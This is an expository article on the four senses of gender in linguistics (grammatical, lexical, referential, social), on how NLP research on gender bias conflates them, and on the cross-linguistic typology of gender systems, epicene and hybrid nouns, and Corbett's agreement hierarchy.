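# Grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender in language, and how research on gender bias in NLP confuses them

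## Four meanings of gender in the study of language

Linguists use the word "gender" for four things. It can mean a way of sorting nouns, part of the meaning of words such as "mother", the gender a speaker ascribes to a particular person, or the expectations a society attaches to women, men and others. NLP researchers adopted the word with all four meanings, and what their results show often depends on which meaning they had in mind.

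The meanings of gender agree in most sentences about people, so they are easy to confuse. The German noun "Mädchen" (girl) shows that they can differ. Its grammatical gender is neuter, like that of "Nest" (nest), but its meaning is female. Speakers usually use it to refer to a girl, but they can also refer to a man with the idiom "Mädchen für alles", which literally means "girl for everything" and is close to the English "handyman".

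"Mädchen" (girl) is neuter because it ends in "-chen". This suffix means roughly "little", and every noun formed with it is neuter, whatever the gender of the original noun. Busley and Nübling, in *Referring to women using feminine and neuter gender*, give the example of "Tochter" (daughter), which is feminine, and "Sohn" (son), which is masculine, while "Töchterchen" and "Söhnchen" are both neuter. Mark Twain complained about such mismatches between gender and sex in an 1880 essay on "the awful German language". Sally McConnell-Ginet answers, in a chapter of Corbett's *The Expression of Gender* (2014), that native speakers do not think of a "Mädchen" as a being without a sex.

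The suffix may not fully explain why some words for women are neuter, though. Busley and Nübling point to English loans such as "das Girl" and "das Pin-up", which are neuter without such a suffix. They connect the pattern with old attitudes to young and unmarried women, which suggests that social attitudes can affect grammatical gender.

### A test for each meaning

**Grammatical gender** is the sorting of nouns into classes that affect the form of other words, such as articles and adjectives. The German noun "Mädchen" ("girl"), for example, takes the neuter article "das", while a feminine noun would take "die" and a masculine one "der". These forms show a noun's class regardless of its meaning, so the test also works on nouns for objects such as tables and moons. English is usually considered to lack grammatical gender because its articles and adjectives don't change to agree with the noun.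 Some linguists count the choice between "he" and "she" as a remnant of grammatical gender. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2021) does not, but notes that the point is disputed.

**Lexical gender** is femaleness or maleness as part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "uncle" or "Mrs." It is present even when the word refers to no particular person. Cao and Daumé III give the example "Every son loves his parents". The sentence isn't about a particular son whose gender the speaker could be reporting, but most speakers still say "his" because of the meaning of "son".

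**Referential gender** is the gender that an expression ascribes to the particular person it refers to. Identifying it requires knowing whom the speaker means. In English, the pronouns "she" and "he" express it most clearly, but nouns can express it too. "Policeman" has referential gender when a speaker uses it to refer to a particular man, but it has only lexical gender in "every policeman needs to hold others accountable", which refers to no particular person.

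In German, the choice of pronoun can depend on the person referred to, even when the noun, its grammatical gender and its meaning stay the same. After the neuter "das Mädchen" ("the girl"), a speaker may use the neuter pronoun "es" or the feminine "sie". Braun and Haig, in a 2010 study that Busley and Nübling report, found that speakers mostly chose the neuter for girls under 18 and were more likely to choose the feminine for girls of 18.

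**Social gender** is the set of roles, traits and expectations that a society attaches to gender. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman because they expect librarians to be women. The sentence itself doesn't indicate the cousin's gender, since "cousin" is neither female nor male in meaning, there is no gendered pronoun, and English has no grammatical gender. The same expectations also work outside language, as when a patient who knows a nurse is coming imagines the nurse's face and clothes.

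A rough test for social gender is to contradict it. "My cousin is a librarian, and he loves the job" may briefly surprise a listener, but "My aunt is a librarian, and he loves the job" sounds like a mistake. The test is rough because context can override lexical gender too. Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, gives the example of a cowgirl who "left his lasso in the kitchen". If the setting is a farmhouse, the sentence is odd, and the speaker most likely means to insult someone. If it is a Halloween party, the sentence is fine, since the cowgirl may be a man in costume. The difference between a word's meaning and a stereotype is therefore partly a matter of degree, since overriding the gender of "cowgirl" takes much more context than overriding that of "librarian".

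The table applies the tests to a few expressions. A dash means that the kind of gender in question contributes nothing there.

| Expression | Grammatical | Lexical | Referential | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German "das Mädchen", of a particular girl | neuter | female | female | – |
| German "Mädchen für alles", of a particular man | neuter | female | male | – |
| German "die Person" (the person), of a man, with "er" (he) following | feminine | – | male | – |
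| "son" in "Every son loves his parents" | – | male | – (no particular son) | – |
| "cousin" in "My cousin is a librarian" | – | – | – (a particular person, but no gendered wording) | many hearers expect a woman |

### Where the division comes from

For a long time, "gender" in linguistics meant only grammatical gender. Stańczak (2023) recounts in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* that feminist scholars began in the mid-1970s to use the word for the social organisation of relations between the sexes. Anyone writing about language and women then had two technical senses to distinguish, and McConnell-Ginet had to define both in a 1988 chapter before getting to the argument.

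Marlis Hellinger drew a finer distinction in 1990, between linguistic gender, sex and social gender. Östen Dahl drew another in 2000, between gender that is part of a noun's meaning and gender that depends on the person or thing the noun refers to. Hellinger and Bußmann's 2001 introduction to *Gender Across Languages* covers all four meanings under the names that later research uses. It has a section each on grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender, and another on "false generics", masculine or male words that speakers use for everybody.

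Hellinger and Bußmann had a practical reason to want more than one category of gender. Their three volumes describe thirty languages, and they explain in the preface to the last volume (2003) that contributors were to treat the same issues for each language in the same terms. Some of these languages, including Turkish and Finnish, have no grammatical gender, so contributors would have had almost nothing to write about them if that were the only category. But Turkish still has lexical gender in words such as the one for "mother", and social gender in its speakers' expectations about whether a nurse is a woman or a man.

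Cao and Daumé III brought this division into NLP research in a 2020 conference paper and a longer 2021 journal article. (They cite a 2015 work by Hellinger and Heiko Motschenbacher rather than the 2001 introduction.) They objected that earlier papers had treated "gendered words" as a single category. A researcher who groups "mother", "she" and "nurse" together cannot tell whether a program has learned a fact about English or a stereotype. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) gives much the same list as background to its review of 304 papers.

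Not all researchers use these labels the same way. Busley and Nübling use "referential gender" for cases where the thing a noun refers to determines the noun's grammatical gender. German ship names are feminine, so a ship named after Einstein is "die Albert Einstein". City names are neuter, even Darmstadt, which ends in the feminine noun for "town". In Cao and Daumé's sense, a ship has no referential gender, because nobody is describing it as a woman. "Semantic gender" is used even less consistently, since some authors mean lexical gender by it and others mean lexical and social gender together.

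Ackerman divided gender into three kinds to explain how a reader decides that a pronoun and an earlier noun refer to the same person. Grammatical gender is much the same as above. Conceptual gender is the gender a perceiver infers and uses to classify someone. Bio-social gender is a person's own gender, made up of body, upbringing, cultural norms, self-presentation and identity, and an outsider cannot be sure of it without asking.

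An old riddle shows how the two schemes differ. A man dies in a car crash and his injured son goes to hospital, where the surgeon says, "This boy is my son." People get stuck because they assume the surgeon is a man. The fourfold scheme classes this assumption as social gender. Ackerman's scheme classes it as conceptual gender, because it happens in the reader's mind, and the femaleness of "cowgirl" falls in the same category. Conceptual gender therefore covers most of what the fourfold scheme divides among words, references and stereotypes. Cao and Daumé III match conceptual gender with their referential gender, and bio-social gender with social gender, but say neither match is exact.

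The fourfold scheme is probably handier than Ackerman's for work on texts. Lexical and referential gender are expressed in the wording, so a researcher can replace "mother" with "parent" or "she" with "they" and see what changes. Its weakness is that none of the four kinds is the gender of the person referred to. A pronoun can ascribe the wrong gender to someone, which Ackerman's scheme can account for and the fourfold scheme cannot.

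### Sex, social gender and gender identity

McConnell-Ginet defines sex to include the division of humans and many other animals into female and male according to their reproductive potential. Social gender consists of the institutions, ideas and habits that people attach to that division. English pronouns do not always match the sex of what they refer to. Speakers call boats "she", and some call every dog "he" and every cat "she". Textbooks say that English pronouns follow "natural" gender, meaning sex, but McConnell-Ginet prefers the term "notional" gender, arguing that pronouns follow people's ideas about sex at least as much as sex itself.

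Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and it can differ from everything that others see. A transgender person, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, may for years dress, act and answer to pronouns in line with that assignment. Referential gender and social expectation then agree with each other, but neither matches the person's identity. Pronouns can also change when identity does not, as with some men who perform in drag and are called "she" on stage and "he" afterwards.

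People disagree about all three concepts. Cao and Daumé III describe a "folk" view that there are exactly two genders, that anatomy or chromosomes determine a person's gender, and that it never changes. They consider this view mistaken and harmful, but as widespread in the sciences as outside them. On the view they favour, some people are non-binary (neither women nor men), some people's gender changes over time, and some have no gender. Those who reject the folk view do not all agree. On one influential account, gender is something that people do and that others hold them accountable for. Julia Serano and others object that this leaves out how people experience their own gender.

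The boundary of sex is also disputed. Ackerman defines sex by chromosomes and anatomy and denies that it is strictly binary, because these traits can diverge. For example, people with complete androgen insensitivity may have XY chromosomes and a predominantly female body. Some authors reserve "female" and "male" for sex and use "woman" and "man" for gender, but Cao and Daumé III use "female" and "male" for gender. They are therefore not making a claim about anatomy when they call the lexical gender of "mother" female.

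Much of the linguistics doesn't depend on settling this dispute. "Mädchen", for example, is neuter on every theory of gender. The dispute matters when someone asks whether a text or a program has misgendered a person, meaning that it refers to them with gendered language that does not match their gender, because the answer requires a view of what their gender is. Many cases are still easy. For example, women who are professors of computer science get emails that begin "Dear Sir" because the writers expect professors to be men.

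### What language software has to do with it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, for example to translate text or answer questions. In NLP, a word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that occur nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Coreference resolution means deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same entity, for instance who "her" is in "John and Mary visited her mother". A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or a word that a researcher has blanked out.

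"Gender bias" in this research usually means systematic unequal treatment on the basis of gender, a definition that Stańczak and Augenstein take from earlier work. They distinguish representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays a group (for example, by repeating a stereotype), from allocational harm, which concerns what people get or fail to get, such as a job interview. Researchers often measure something more limited than either harm. One well-known test, which Kurita and colleagues published in 2019 and Stańczak describes, gives a language model a sentence such as "she is a programmer" with words blanked out and compares how strongly the model predicts "he" and "she", after adjusting for its baseline tendency to predict each pronoun.

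In that test, researchers use pronouns to draw a conclusion about stereotypes. The central problem of this field is that researchers observe one kind of gender and draw conclusions about another. They have to infer expectations because nobody can observe them directly in a text. But the inference needs a justification, which may hold for one word or language and fail for another.

A simple measure of association makes the difficulty visible. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

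PMI(a, w) = log [ p(a, w) / ( p(a) · p(w) ) ]

Here p(a, w) is the probability that a gender a and a word w occur together, and p(a) and p(w) are their separate probabilities. If the two are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is zero. Stańczak expects a high value for "female" and "wife", and a value near zero for "female" and "loving" in text without bias. That seems right, but PMI does not distinguish a high value that comes from a word's meaning, as with "wife", from one that comes from what people expect of women, as it would with "loving". Researchers have to know beforehand that "wife" has lexical gender and exclude it.

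Grammatical gender can also produce a high score. In Stańczak's example sentence about a beautiful stork that built a nest, the German word for "beautiful" takes a masculine form ("schöner"), as do the Polish words for "beautiful" and "built", because the word for "stork" is masculine in both languages. A count of masculine forms would include all of these, although they have nothing to do with what anyone thinks of men.

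Conclusions about individual people have the same problem. Cao and Daumé III warn that in English it is too easy to treat learning someone's pronoun as learning their gender, which rules out people who go by both "she" and "he" or by neither. When a text has no pronoun, researchers often use the person's first name as a proxy for gender. Stańczak and Augenstein note that Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish, and that many Chinese and Turkish first names go with any gender. Words that people choose to describe themselves are much safer proxies. In a study of ambassadors on social media, Stańczak and colleagues labelled a person a woman if the profile read "mother to three children", though they were still inferring the person's gender from the meaning of a word.

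## How languages sort nouns into genders

A language has grammatical gender only if other words change their form to match its nouns. Corbett's *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS), illustrates this with three Russian sentences that mean "The magazine/book/letter lay on the table". The verb is "ležal" with "žurnal" (magazine), "ležala" with "kniga" (book) and "ležalo" with "pis'mo" (letter). The sentences have the same number, case and structure, so the form of the verb must depend on the noun.

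Other Russian nouns take the same verb forms as these three. "Mal'čik" (boy) takes "ležal", as "magazine" does, and "sestra" (sister) takes "ležala", as "book" does. Linguists call the gender of "letter" neuter. They call the other two masculine and feminine because these genders contain the nouns for males and females, but calling "magazine" masculine does not mean that a magazine is male.

A language can have separate words for females and males without having grammatical gender. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has "tádà" for a boy or son and "férò" for a girl or daughter, but no other word changes to match them, so its gender is only lexical. Corbett points out that vocabularies contain many such contrasts, for instance between concrete and abstract nouns, and that nobody treats each one as a grammatical category.

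A noun's ending does not prove its gender. Many feminine nouns in Russian end in "-a", but so does "djadja" (uncle), which is masculine because it takes the masculine verb form "ležal" (lay). In the Bantu languages of Africa, nouns carry markers of their class, but even there Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, accept only the forms of the words that agree with the noun as evidence.

### Classifiers and noun classes

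Gender is one of several ways languages sort nouns. Many languages also have a set of words for counting different kinds of things, like "head" in the English "eighty head of cattle". Linguists call these words numeral classifiers. Like genders, they sort nouns by kind, but they don't make other words agree with the noun. Tariana, a language of Brazil, has both. Classifiers can also turn into genders over time, as they have in Ngan'gityemerri in northern Australia.

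Whether linguists say "gender" or "noun class" depends mostly on tradition. Kannada, spoken in southern India, and Godoberi, spoken in the Caucasus, both sort nouns into three groups by similar rules. Specialists call these groups genders in Kannada and noun classes in Godoberi, but Corbett treats both as gender.

Linguists also differ in how they count genders. Older work on Bantu languages often gives about twenty noun classes because it counts the singular and plural of a noun separately. Corbett counts them together and gets seven to ten genders for a typical Bantu language. On this approach, two nouns have the same gender if the words that agree with them always take the same form when number, case and everything else about the sentence are the same.

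Romanian shows why the definition has to be exact. Linguists have argued for decades over whether it has two genders or three. The adjective "good" is "bun" with "bărbat" (man) and "bună" with "fată" (girl), and in the plural it is "buni" for men and "bune" for girls. "Scaun" (chair) takes "bun" in the singular, like "man", and "bune" in the plural, like "girl". Since "chair" doesn't match either noun in both singular and plural, Kibort and Corbett count three genders of noun, although adjectives have only two forms in the singular and two in the plural.

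NLP researchers have inherited both terms. Universal Dependencies, a standard for annotating grammar in many languages, has separate labels for gender and noun class. According to Universal Dependencies' *NounClass*, "gender" usually means two to four categories that correlate with sex, and "noun class" means ten to twenty, though the boundary is not sharp. A researcher who searches annotated text for only the gender label will therefore miss the Bantu languages.

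### How common gender is

Of the 257 languages that Corbett classifies in WALS, 145 have no gender, 50 have two genders, 26 have three, 12 have four and 24 have five or more. So 112 of the languages, or 44%, have gender. Nigerian Fula has the most genders, around twenty, depending on the dialect.

Related languages tend to be alike in whether they have gender. Most Indo-European languages have it. German has kept three genders and French has reduced them to two, but Armenian has lost them. Gender is also common in Niger-Congo, the large African family that includes Bantu. Of the 21 Austronesian languages in the sample, only Tagalog has gender, having partly borrowed the Spanish system. Sino-Tibetan languages, including Mandarin, generally lack it.

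Every gender system groups some nouns by meaning, and Corbett calls this the semantic core in *Sex-based and non-sex-based gender systems*. In most systems the core is sex, so nouns for women share one gender and nouns for men another. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) reports that 84 of the 112 gender systems in WALS, or 75%, are sex-based. In the other 28, the core is some form of animacy, such as the difference between living and non-living things.

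Sex is three times as common as animacy as a factor in noun gender in WALS, but animacy is more common in Grambank, a newer and larger database of more than 2,000 languages. Grambank's contributors recorded the difference between masculine and feminine as a factor in 410 languages and not in 1,796, with 177 unknown. *Feature GB053* lists animacy as a factor in 510 languages and not in 1,667, with 204 unknown.

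The figures differ partly because Corbett places each language in one category, while a language can count towards both of the Grambank figures. Czech nouns, for example, are masculine, feminine or neuter, but masculine nouns for living beings also take different endings from masculine nouns for things. The choice of languages probably matters too. Niger-Congo has almost 1,500 languages, many with genders that have little to do with sex, and Austronesian has some 1,250, almost all without gender. WALS includes only 23 Niger-Congo languages and 21 Austronesian ones. A larger sample is likely to contain more from both families, which would raise the figure for animacy and lower the share of languages with sex-based gender.

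### Gender without sex, and sex with conditions

Ojibwe, an Algonquian language of North America, has two genders, animate and inanimate. According to Valentine's *Nouns*, a guide to the southwestern dialect, all nouns for people, spirits, animals and trees are animate, while most nouns for tools, furniture and other manufactured things are inanimate. The plural ends in "-g" for animate nouns, as in "ikwewag" (women), and in "-n" for inanimate ones, as in "onaaganan" (plates).

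By Corbett's criterion, the evidence for gender comes from other words, above all verbs, and not from these plural endings, which are on the nouns themselves. In East Cree, a related language, *Gender (animate-inanimate)* gives "waapahtam" for "she sees" when the thing seen is a knife and "waapameu" when it is a man, and speakers cannot swap them. Ojibwe verbs reflect animacy too, but the language makes no grammatical distinction between "he" and "she", according to TESL Ontario's *The least you should know about the Ojibwa language*. Speakers can still say whether they mean a woman ("ikwe") or a man ("inini"). Corbett considers "gender" the right word for such systems because they have the same structure as sex-based ones.

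Some animate nouns in Ojibwe are surprising, such as the words for cars, pants, kettles, snowshoes, playing cards and money. One explanation is that speakers treat a noun as animate if they attribute power to the thing it names. Strauss and Brightman proposed this for Cheyenne in 1982, and Regna Darnell made a similar argument for Cree. On Darnell's account, a hide is animate because it retains the power of the animal, and pants are animate because they are in contact with the reproductive organs.

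Valentine is not fully convinced, because Ojibwe people don't seem to regard snowshoes or pants as especially sacred, and power does not explain why "my calf" and "my nostril" are animate. The theory is also hard to refute if a mere association with something powerful is enough to make a noun animate. Quinn (2018), in *Productivity vs predictability*, studied four other Algonquian languages and sees animate gender as the changing result of a process that keeps reorganising the vocabulary. Quinn concluded that animate nouns are neither a list to memorise nor a group that shares one hidden feature.

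Speakers can also use the same word in either gender. "Makizin" is inanimate when it means a shoe and animate when it means a tire. In a traditional story, a mirror visits a young man who is fasting for a vision. The word for "mirror" is normally inanimate, but it becomes animate when the mirror returns as a spirit.

In a sex-based gender system, a noun's gender can also depend on a person's marital status or community. Kibort and Corbett describe dialects of southern Polish in which nouns for girls and unmarried women of any age are neuter. Unmarried women use neuter forms about themselves and switch to feminine forms immediately after their church wedding. In Yuchi, a Native American language, only nouns for members of the Yuchi community are masculine or feminine, according to Grambank. Nouns for all other people share a gender with nouns for animals.

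### How speakers know a noun's gender

Speakers have to know a noun's gender before they can make other words agree with it. Corbett's *Systems of Gender Assignment* divides the 112 gender languages in WALS by the rules speakers use to determine a noun's gender. The rules depend on meaning alone in 53 languages and on both meaning and form in 59. Linguists know of no language in which the rules depend on form alone.

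In **Kannada**, a noun's gender depends only on its meaning. Nouns for men are masculine, such as "appa" (father), and nouns for women are feminine, such as "amma" (mother). Nouns for gods, demons and heavenly bodies are also masculine or feminine. For example, "candra" (moon) is masculine. All other nouns are neuter, including "na:yi" (dog) and the nouns for infants.

**Qafar**, a language of Ethiopia and Djibouti, assigns gender first by meaning and then by sound. As in Kannada, nouns for males are masculine and nouns for females are feminine. Any other noun is feminine if it ends in an accented vowel, like "karmà" (autumn). Otherwise it is masculine, like "gilàl" (winter), which ends in a consonant, and "tàmu" (taste), which ends in an unaccented vowel.

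The sound rule would also give the right gender for most words for people, such as "barrà" (woman or wife) and "bàqla" (husband). It fails for "abbà" (father), which ends in an accented vowel but is masculine, so Qafar speakers must also use meaning.

**Russian** also has two steps, but the second depends on how the noun inflects, meaning how its endings change with its role in the sentence. Russian has four main patterns. The table gives two forms for each, roughly meaning "of the magazine" and "by means of the magazine".

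| Pattern | Noun | "of" | "by means of" | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | žurnal (magazine) | žurnala | žurnalom | masculine |
| II | gazeta (newspaper) | gazety | gazetoj | feminine |
| III | kost' (bone) | kosti | kost'ju | feminine |
| IV | pis'mo (letter) | pis'ma | pis'mom | neuter |

A speaker who knows a noun's pattern can work out its gender. The gender doesn't always determine the pattern, since a feminine noun may follow pattern II or III. "Djadja" (uncle) follows pattern II and would be feminine by this rule, but its meaning makes it masculine.

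When a noun's meaning and form point to different genders, meaning normally determines the gender, according to Corbett. The German noun "Mädchen" (girl) is an exception, since it is neuter despite its meaning. Meaning may normally take priority because of how gender systems develop. In all the convincing accounts of their origin, they depend on meaning at first, and rules about form can develop later. Those rules then settle the cases that meaning leaves open.

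### Why "arbitrary" is too strong

Gygax and colleagues say the gender of nouns for things is mostly arbitrary in relation to meaning. This is hard to dispute for Russian, where "avtomobil'" and "mašina" both mean "car" but the first is masculine and the second feminine, while "taksi" (taxi) is neuter. The words for "eye", "cheek" and "ear" also have three different genders. Russian speakers are very unlikely to have beliefs about cars and faces that would explain these differences.

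Speakers mostly don't have to memorise the gender of each noun, although the word "arbitrary" suggests that they do. Corbett reports that in every language that has been studied carefully, rules predict the gender of at least 85% of nouns, and usually many more. Russian "mašina" (car) is feminine because it inflects like "gazeta". Its gender is therefore predictable, although cars are not feminine in any other sense.

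The gender of some nouns is hard to explain. Bininj Gun-Wok, a language of northern Australia, has a vegetable gender that includes plants, fire, boats, planes and cars, while its nouns for reptiles, birds and fish are split between masculine and feminine with no known pattern. *Nominal gender*, a chapter on another language with four genders, describes two inanimate genders, with 452 and 195 recorded nouns, and finds no obvious reason in meaning or sound for a noun to be in one or the other.

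Grambank's *Feature GB321* counts 214 languages with a large class of nouns that neither meaning nor sound predicts, and 1,745 without one, and lists 173 as unknown. The count of 214 probably overstates how much speakers have to memorise. It includes Mullukmulluk, an Australian language with one class for plants and vegetable food, one for trees, one for animals that people hunt, and a fourth for everything else. The nouns in the fourth class have nothing in common, but a speaker can easily predict that they belong there. Corbett treats the Kannada neuter, which is also a class for everything else, as fully predictable. The Grambank question also leaves out inflection, which is the main clue to a noun's gender in Russian.

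### Does English have gender?

English articles, adjectives and verbs do not mark gender, so the argument that English has gender depends on its pronouns. If "she" agrees with "girl" in the way that the Russian verb "ležala" (lay) agrees with "kniga" (book), then English has gender by Corbett's criterion.

Corbett and most other linguists who work on agreement accept this, and Corbett counts English as a gender language in WALS. Michael Barlow concluded in 1992 that there is no good reason to separate the link between a pronoun and its noun from other kinds of agreement. English is still unusual, because very few languages, such as Defaka in Nigeria, show gender only in their pronouns.

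Other linguists use different criteria for gender. In CrossGram's online version of the data from Johanna Nichols's *Linguistic Diversity in Space and Time*, a language does not count as having gender merely because it distinguishes "he" from "she". Grambank's definition requires agreement within the noun phrase or in other inflection. Haynie's *Is there a gender distinction in independent 3rd person pronouns?* explains Grambank's separate question about pronouns.

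A good reason to exclude pronouns is that the English noun often doesn't determine them. A teacher, for example, can be "she" or "he". Corbett's own definition requires agreement that ultimately depends on the type of noun. But the noun does sometimes seem to matter. Speakers can call a ship "she", but they say "the ship which sank", never "the ship who sank". If they said "she" only because they were thinking of the ship as a woman, they should be able to say "who" too.

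Linguists who treat pronouns as evidence of gender disagree about how many genders English has. Corbett finds three, marked by the pronoun pairs "who/he", "who/she" and "which/it". John Payne adds a fourth for ships, and Randolph Quirk and colleagues list nine, with separate classes for words such as "doctor", "baby", "family" and "bull". Kibort and Corbett object that such long lists make English look more different from other languages than it is.

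Most languages do not have gendered personal pronouns. In *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska found no gender in the personal pronouns of 254 out of 378 languages. Another 61 mark gender only in the third person singular, as English does with "he" and "she".

The dispute is partly about how to define agreement, and research on bias does not have to settle it. "She" usually gives information about a person, while the ending of "ležala" may only give information about the word for "book". This difference matters more, and calling both "grammatical gender" hides it. Universal Dependencies' *Gender* reports that English annotation schemes usually leave gender out, so the problem seldom arises in annotated text.

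### Labels for whole languages

Psychologists and NLP researchers often divide languages into "grammatical gender languages" such as Spanish, "natural gender languages" such as English, and "genderless languages" such as Turkish. Gygax and colleagues add two intermediate groups in their index. They designed it for research on how language affects people's ideas of women and men, so they look closely at words for people.

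| Group | Examples | Most nouns for people | Pronouns for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical gender | French, Spanish, Czech, German | separate feminine and masculine forms | agree with the noun or follow the person |
| Grammatical and natural gender | Norwegian, Dutch | one form for everyone | usually show the person's gender |
| Natural gender | English | one form for everyone | show the person's gender |
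| Genderless with a few traces | Oriya, Basque | one form for everyone | one form for everyone |
| Genderless | Turkish, Finnish | one form for everyone | one form for everyone |

Nouns for things have genders in the first two groups, so under the usual three labels German and Dutch would both be grammatical gender languages. The index separates them because their vocabularies differ. French speakers have to choose between "enseignante" and "enseignant" for a teacher, while Dutch and Norwegian speakers mostly use one word, as English speakers do. In a study of how people picture teachers, this difference may matter more than whether the word for "table" has a gender.

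The index also records how a language forms its feminine nouns, where it uses masculine forms for everybody, and which terms lack a counterpart, as "Miss" does in English. Gygax and colleagues based these entries on native speakers' judgement and warn that only studies of texts could show how common each feature is. Of the 15 languages in the index, 14 are Indo-European and the other is Chinese.

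Languages labelled "grammatical gender languages" differ in how they assign nouns to genders. Kannada and Russian both have three genders, but the Kannada feminine is for women and a few beings such as goddesses, while the Russian feminine also includes the words for "newspaper" and "bone". A count of feminine nouns would therefore be a fair measure of how often a Kannada text mentions women, but a very poor one for a Russian text.

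Some definitions of grammatical gender also exclude whole languages. Gygax and colleagues use R. M. W. Dixon's definition, under which a language has grammatical gender only if its noun classes correlate considerably with sex. This suits their purpose, since they study ideas about women and men. Corbett counts Ojibwe as a gender language, but under Dixon's definition it has no grammatical gender. Since it has no separate words for "he" and "she" either, it would probably be classed as genderless, like Turkish.

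McConnell-Ginet calls "natural gender" a myth because English pronouns, whether for people, boats or dogs, follow speakers' ideas about sex as well as sex itself. Someone who calls a stranger "she" is judging by clothes, voice or name, and may be wrong. The label is a useful rough guide, since pronouns match sex in most cases, but it leaves out the speaker's judgement, which is where misgendering comes from.

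The contrast between "natural" and "grammatical" gender also confuses what decides a noun's gender with which words show it. In Kannada, sex decides the gender of nouns for people, much as it is supposed to in English, but Kannada has grammatical gender by any definition.

The label "genderless" leaves out the most, since the languages in this group still have lexical and social gender. Finnish has a few feminine nouns such as "näyttelijätär" (actress), although speakers no longer form new ones with the suffix "-tär". It also has one pronoun for people, "hän", and another for things, "se". Under Haynie's instructions for Grambank, a language has gender in its pronouns if they differ by animacy, so Finnish seems to qualify, even though Gygax and colleagues class it as genderless.

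## How speech about people departs from grammar

In many languages, a noun has a gender, and the person it refers to usually has one too. When the two differ, the words around the noun may take the gender of either. Speakers have no choice about this with some nouns and a lot with others.

### One noun for everyone

The Spanish noun "persona" (person) is feminine whatever the person's gender. In "Pedro es una buena persona" (Pedro is a good person), "una" (a) and "buena" (good) are feminine although Pedro is a man. Linguists call a noun like this epicene. "Víctima" (victim) is also epicene, so a newspaper can write "la víctima, un hombre de 40 años, salió ilesa" (the victim, a man of 40, escaped unhurt), where "ilesa" (unhurt) is feminine because "víctima" is.

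The French noun "la sentinelle" (the guard) is feminine even when the guard is a man. *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) reports that schoolchildren in French-speaking Switzerland learn it as one of a few exceptions to the rule that masculine nouns are for men and feminine nouns for women. Epicene nouns like this one can also be masculine, such as "l'individu" (the individual), which can refer to a woman.

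An epicene noun has grammatical gender but no lexical gender. The feminine endings in the sentence about Pedro give no information about him, and a Spanish speaker learns from his name that he is a man. In their index of languages, Gygax and colleagues advise researchers to exclude such nouns from experiments on grammatical gender because they are exceptions to how gender systems normally work, but translation software still has to handle them.

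### Hybrid nouns

The Russian noun "vrač" (doctor) inflects like "žurnal" (magazine), which would normally make it masculine. But when "vrač" refers to a woman, the words that agree with it may be masculine or feminine. The table shows four ways to combine an adjective and a verb in "the new doctor said" when the doctor is a woman.

| Russian | Adjective "new" | Verb "said" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
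| novyj vrač skazal | masculine | masculine | yes |
| novyj vrač skazala | masculine | feminine | yes |
| novaja vrač skazala | feminine | feminine | yes |
| novaja vrač skazal | feminine | masculine | no |

Linguists call "vrač" a hybrid noun because its agreement varies. The form of "djadja" (uncle) also conflicts with its meaning, but its agreement is always masculine, so such a conflict is not enough to make a noun a hybrid. In *The Agreement Hierarchy revisited*, Corbett (2022) considers it an open question why only some nouns with this conflict become hybrids.

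The border between epicene and hybrid nouns isn't sharp. Adjectives next to "persona" always agree with the noun's grammatical gender, but a pronoun in a later sentence may match the person's gender instead. For this reason, Gygax and colleagues' index groups the French "la personne" with the hybrids.

### The agreement hierarchy

The second row of the table is possible and the fourth is not, and this fits a pattern that Corbett first described in 1979. It concerns four kinds of words that can agree with a noun:

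1. attributive words, such as articles and adjectives that belong to the noun's own phrase ("the new doctor")
2. predicates, such as verbs
3. relative pronouns, such as "who" and "which"
4. personal pronouns, such as "she" and "they"

Corbett's rule applies to any noun that allows more than one kind of agreement. If p is the proportion of cases in which a word follows the meaning of the noun and not its form, then

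p(attributive) ≤ p(predicate) ≤ p(relative pronoun) ≤ p(personal pronoun)

The proportion may stay level from one step to the next, but it never falls.

English nouns such as "family" and "committee" follow the same rule for number. "Family" is singular in form, but a family consists of several people. Speakers say "this family" and never "these family", but many say "my family are coming", and most refer back to the family as "them". Magnus Levin counted singular and plural agreement with 26 such nouns in recorded speech. The table compares his figures with figures for similar nouns in Middle Welsh (roughly the twelfth to fifteenth centuries), both taken from Corbett's article.

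| Share of plural agreement | Attributive | Verb | Relative pronoun | Personal pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken American English | none | 9% | 74% | 94% |
| Spoken British English | none | 32% | 58% | 72% |
| Middle Welsh | 2% | 9% | 53% | 100% |

Some of these figures are based on few examples. The American data has only 43 relative pronouns, and the Welsh 100% is 44 out of 44. The percentages still rise from left to right in every row, though at quite different rates in the two varieties of English.

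For gender, the rule predicts that pronouns will match the person's gender, rather than the noun's, at least as often as articles, adjectives and verbs do. German "Mädchen" (girl) fits, since its article is always neuter and only the personal pronoun can be feminine. Russian "vrač" (doctor) fits too, although speakers can also make the adjective feminine when the doctor is a woman. A language would break the rule if its speakers often used a feminine article with the word for "girl" but always called the girl "it" afterwards.

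The rule describes proportions in a large body of text, so it doesn't forbid particular combinations in one sentence. Russian is stricter. If the adjective follows the doctor's gender, the verb must too, which excludes the fourth row of the table. The University of Konstanz lists a similar restriction for words of the same kind, such as two adjectives before one noun. If their agreement differs, the one further from the noun follows the meaning.

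The hierarchy also doesn't predict how often agreement follows meaning for a particular noun. In Levin's recordings of British speech, "government" took a plural verb 18% of the time and "family" 43%. Some nouns allow a choice of agreement only in the singular or only in the plural. "Vrač" is a hybrid only in the singular, because Russian doesn't distinguish genders in the plural. Serbo-Croatian "gazda" (landlord or boss) takes masculine agreement in the singular but either masculine or feminine in the plural.

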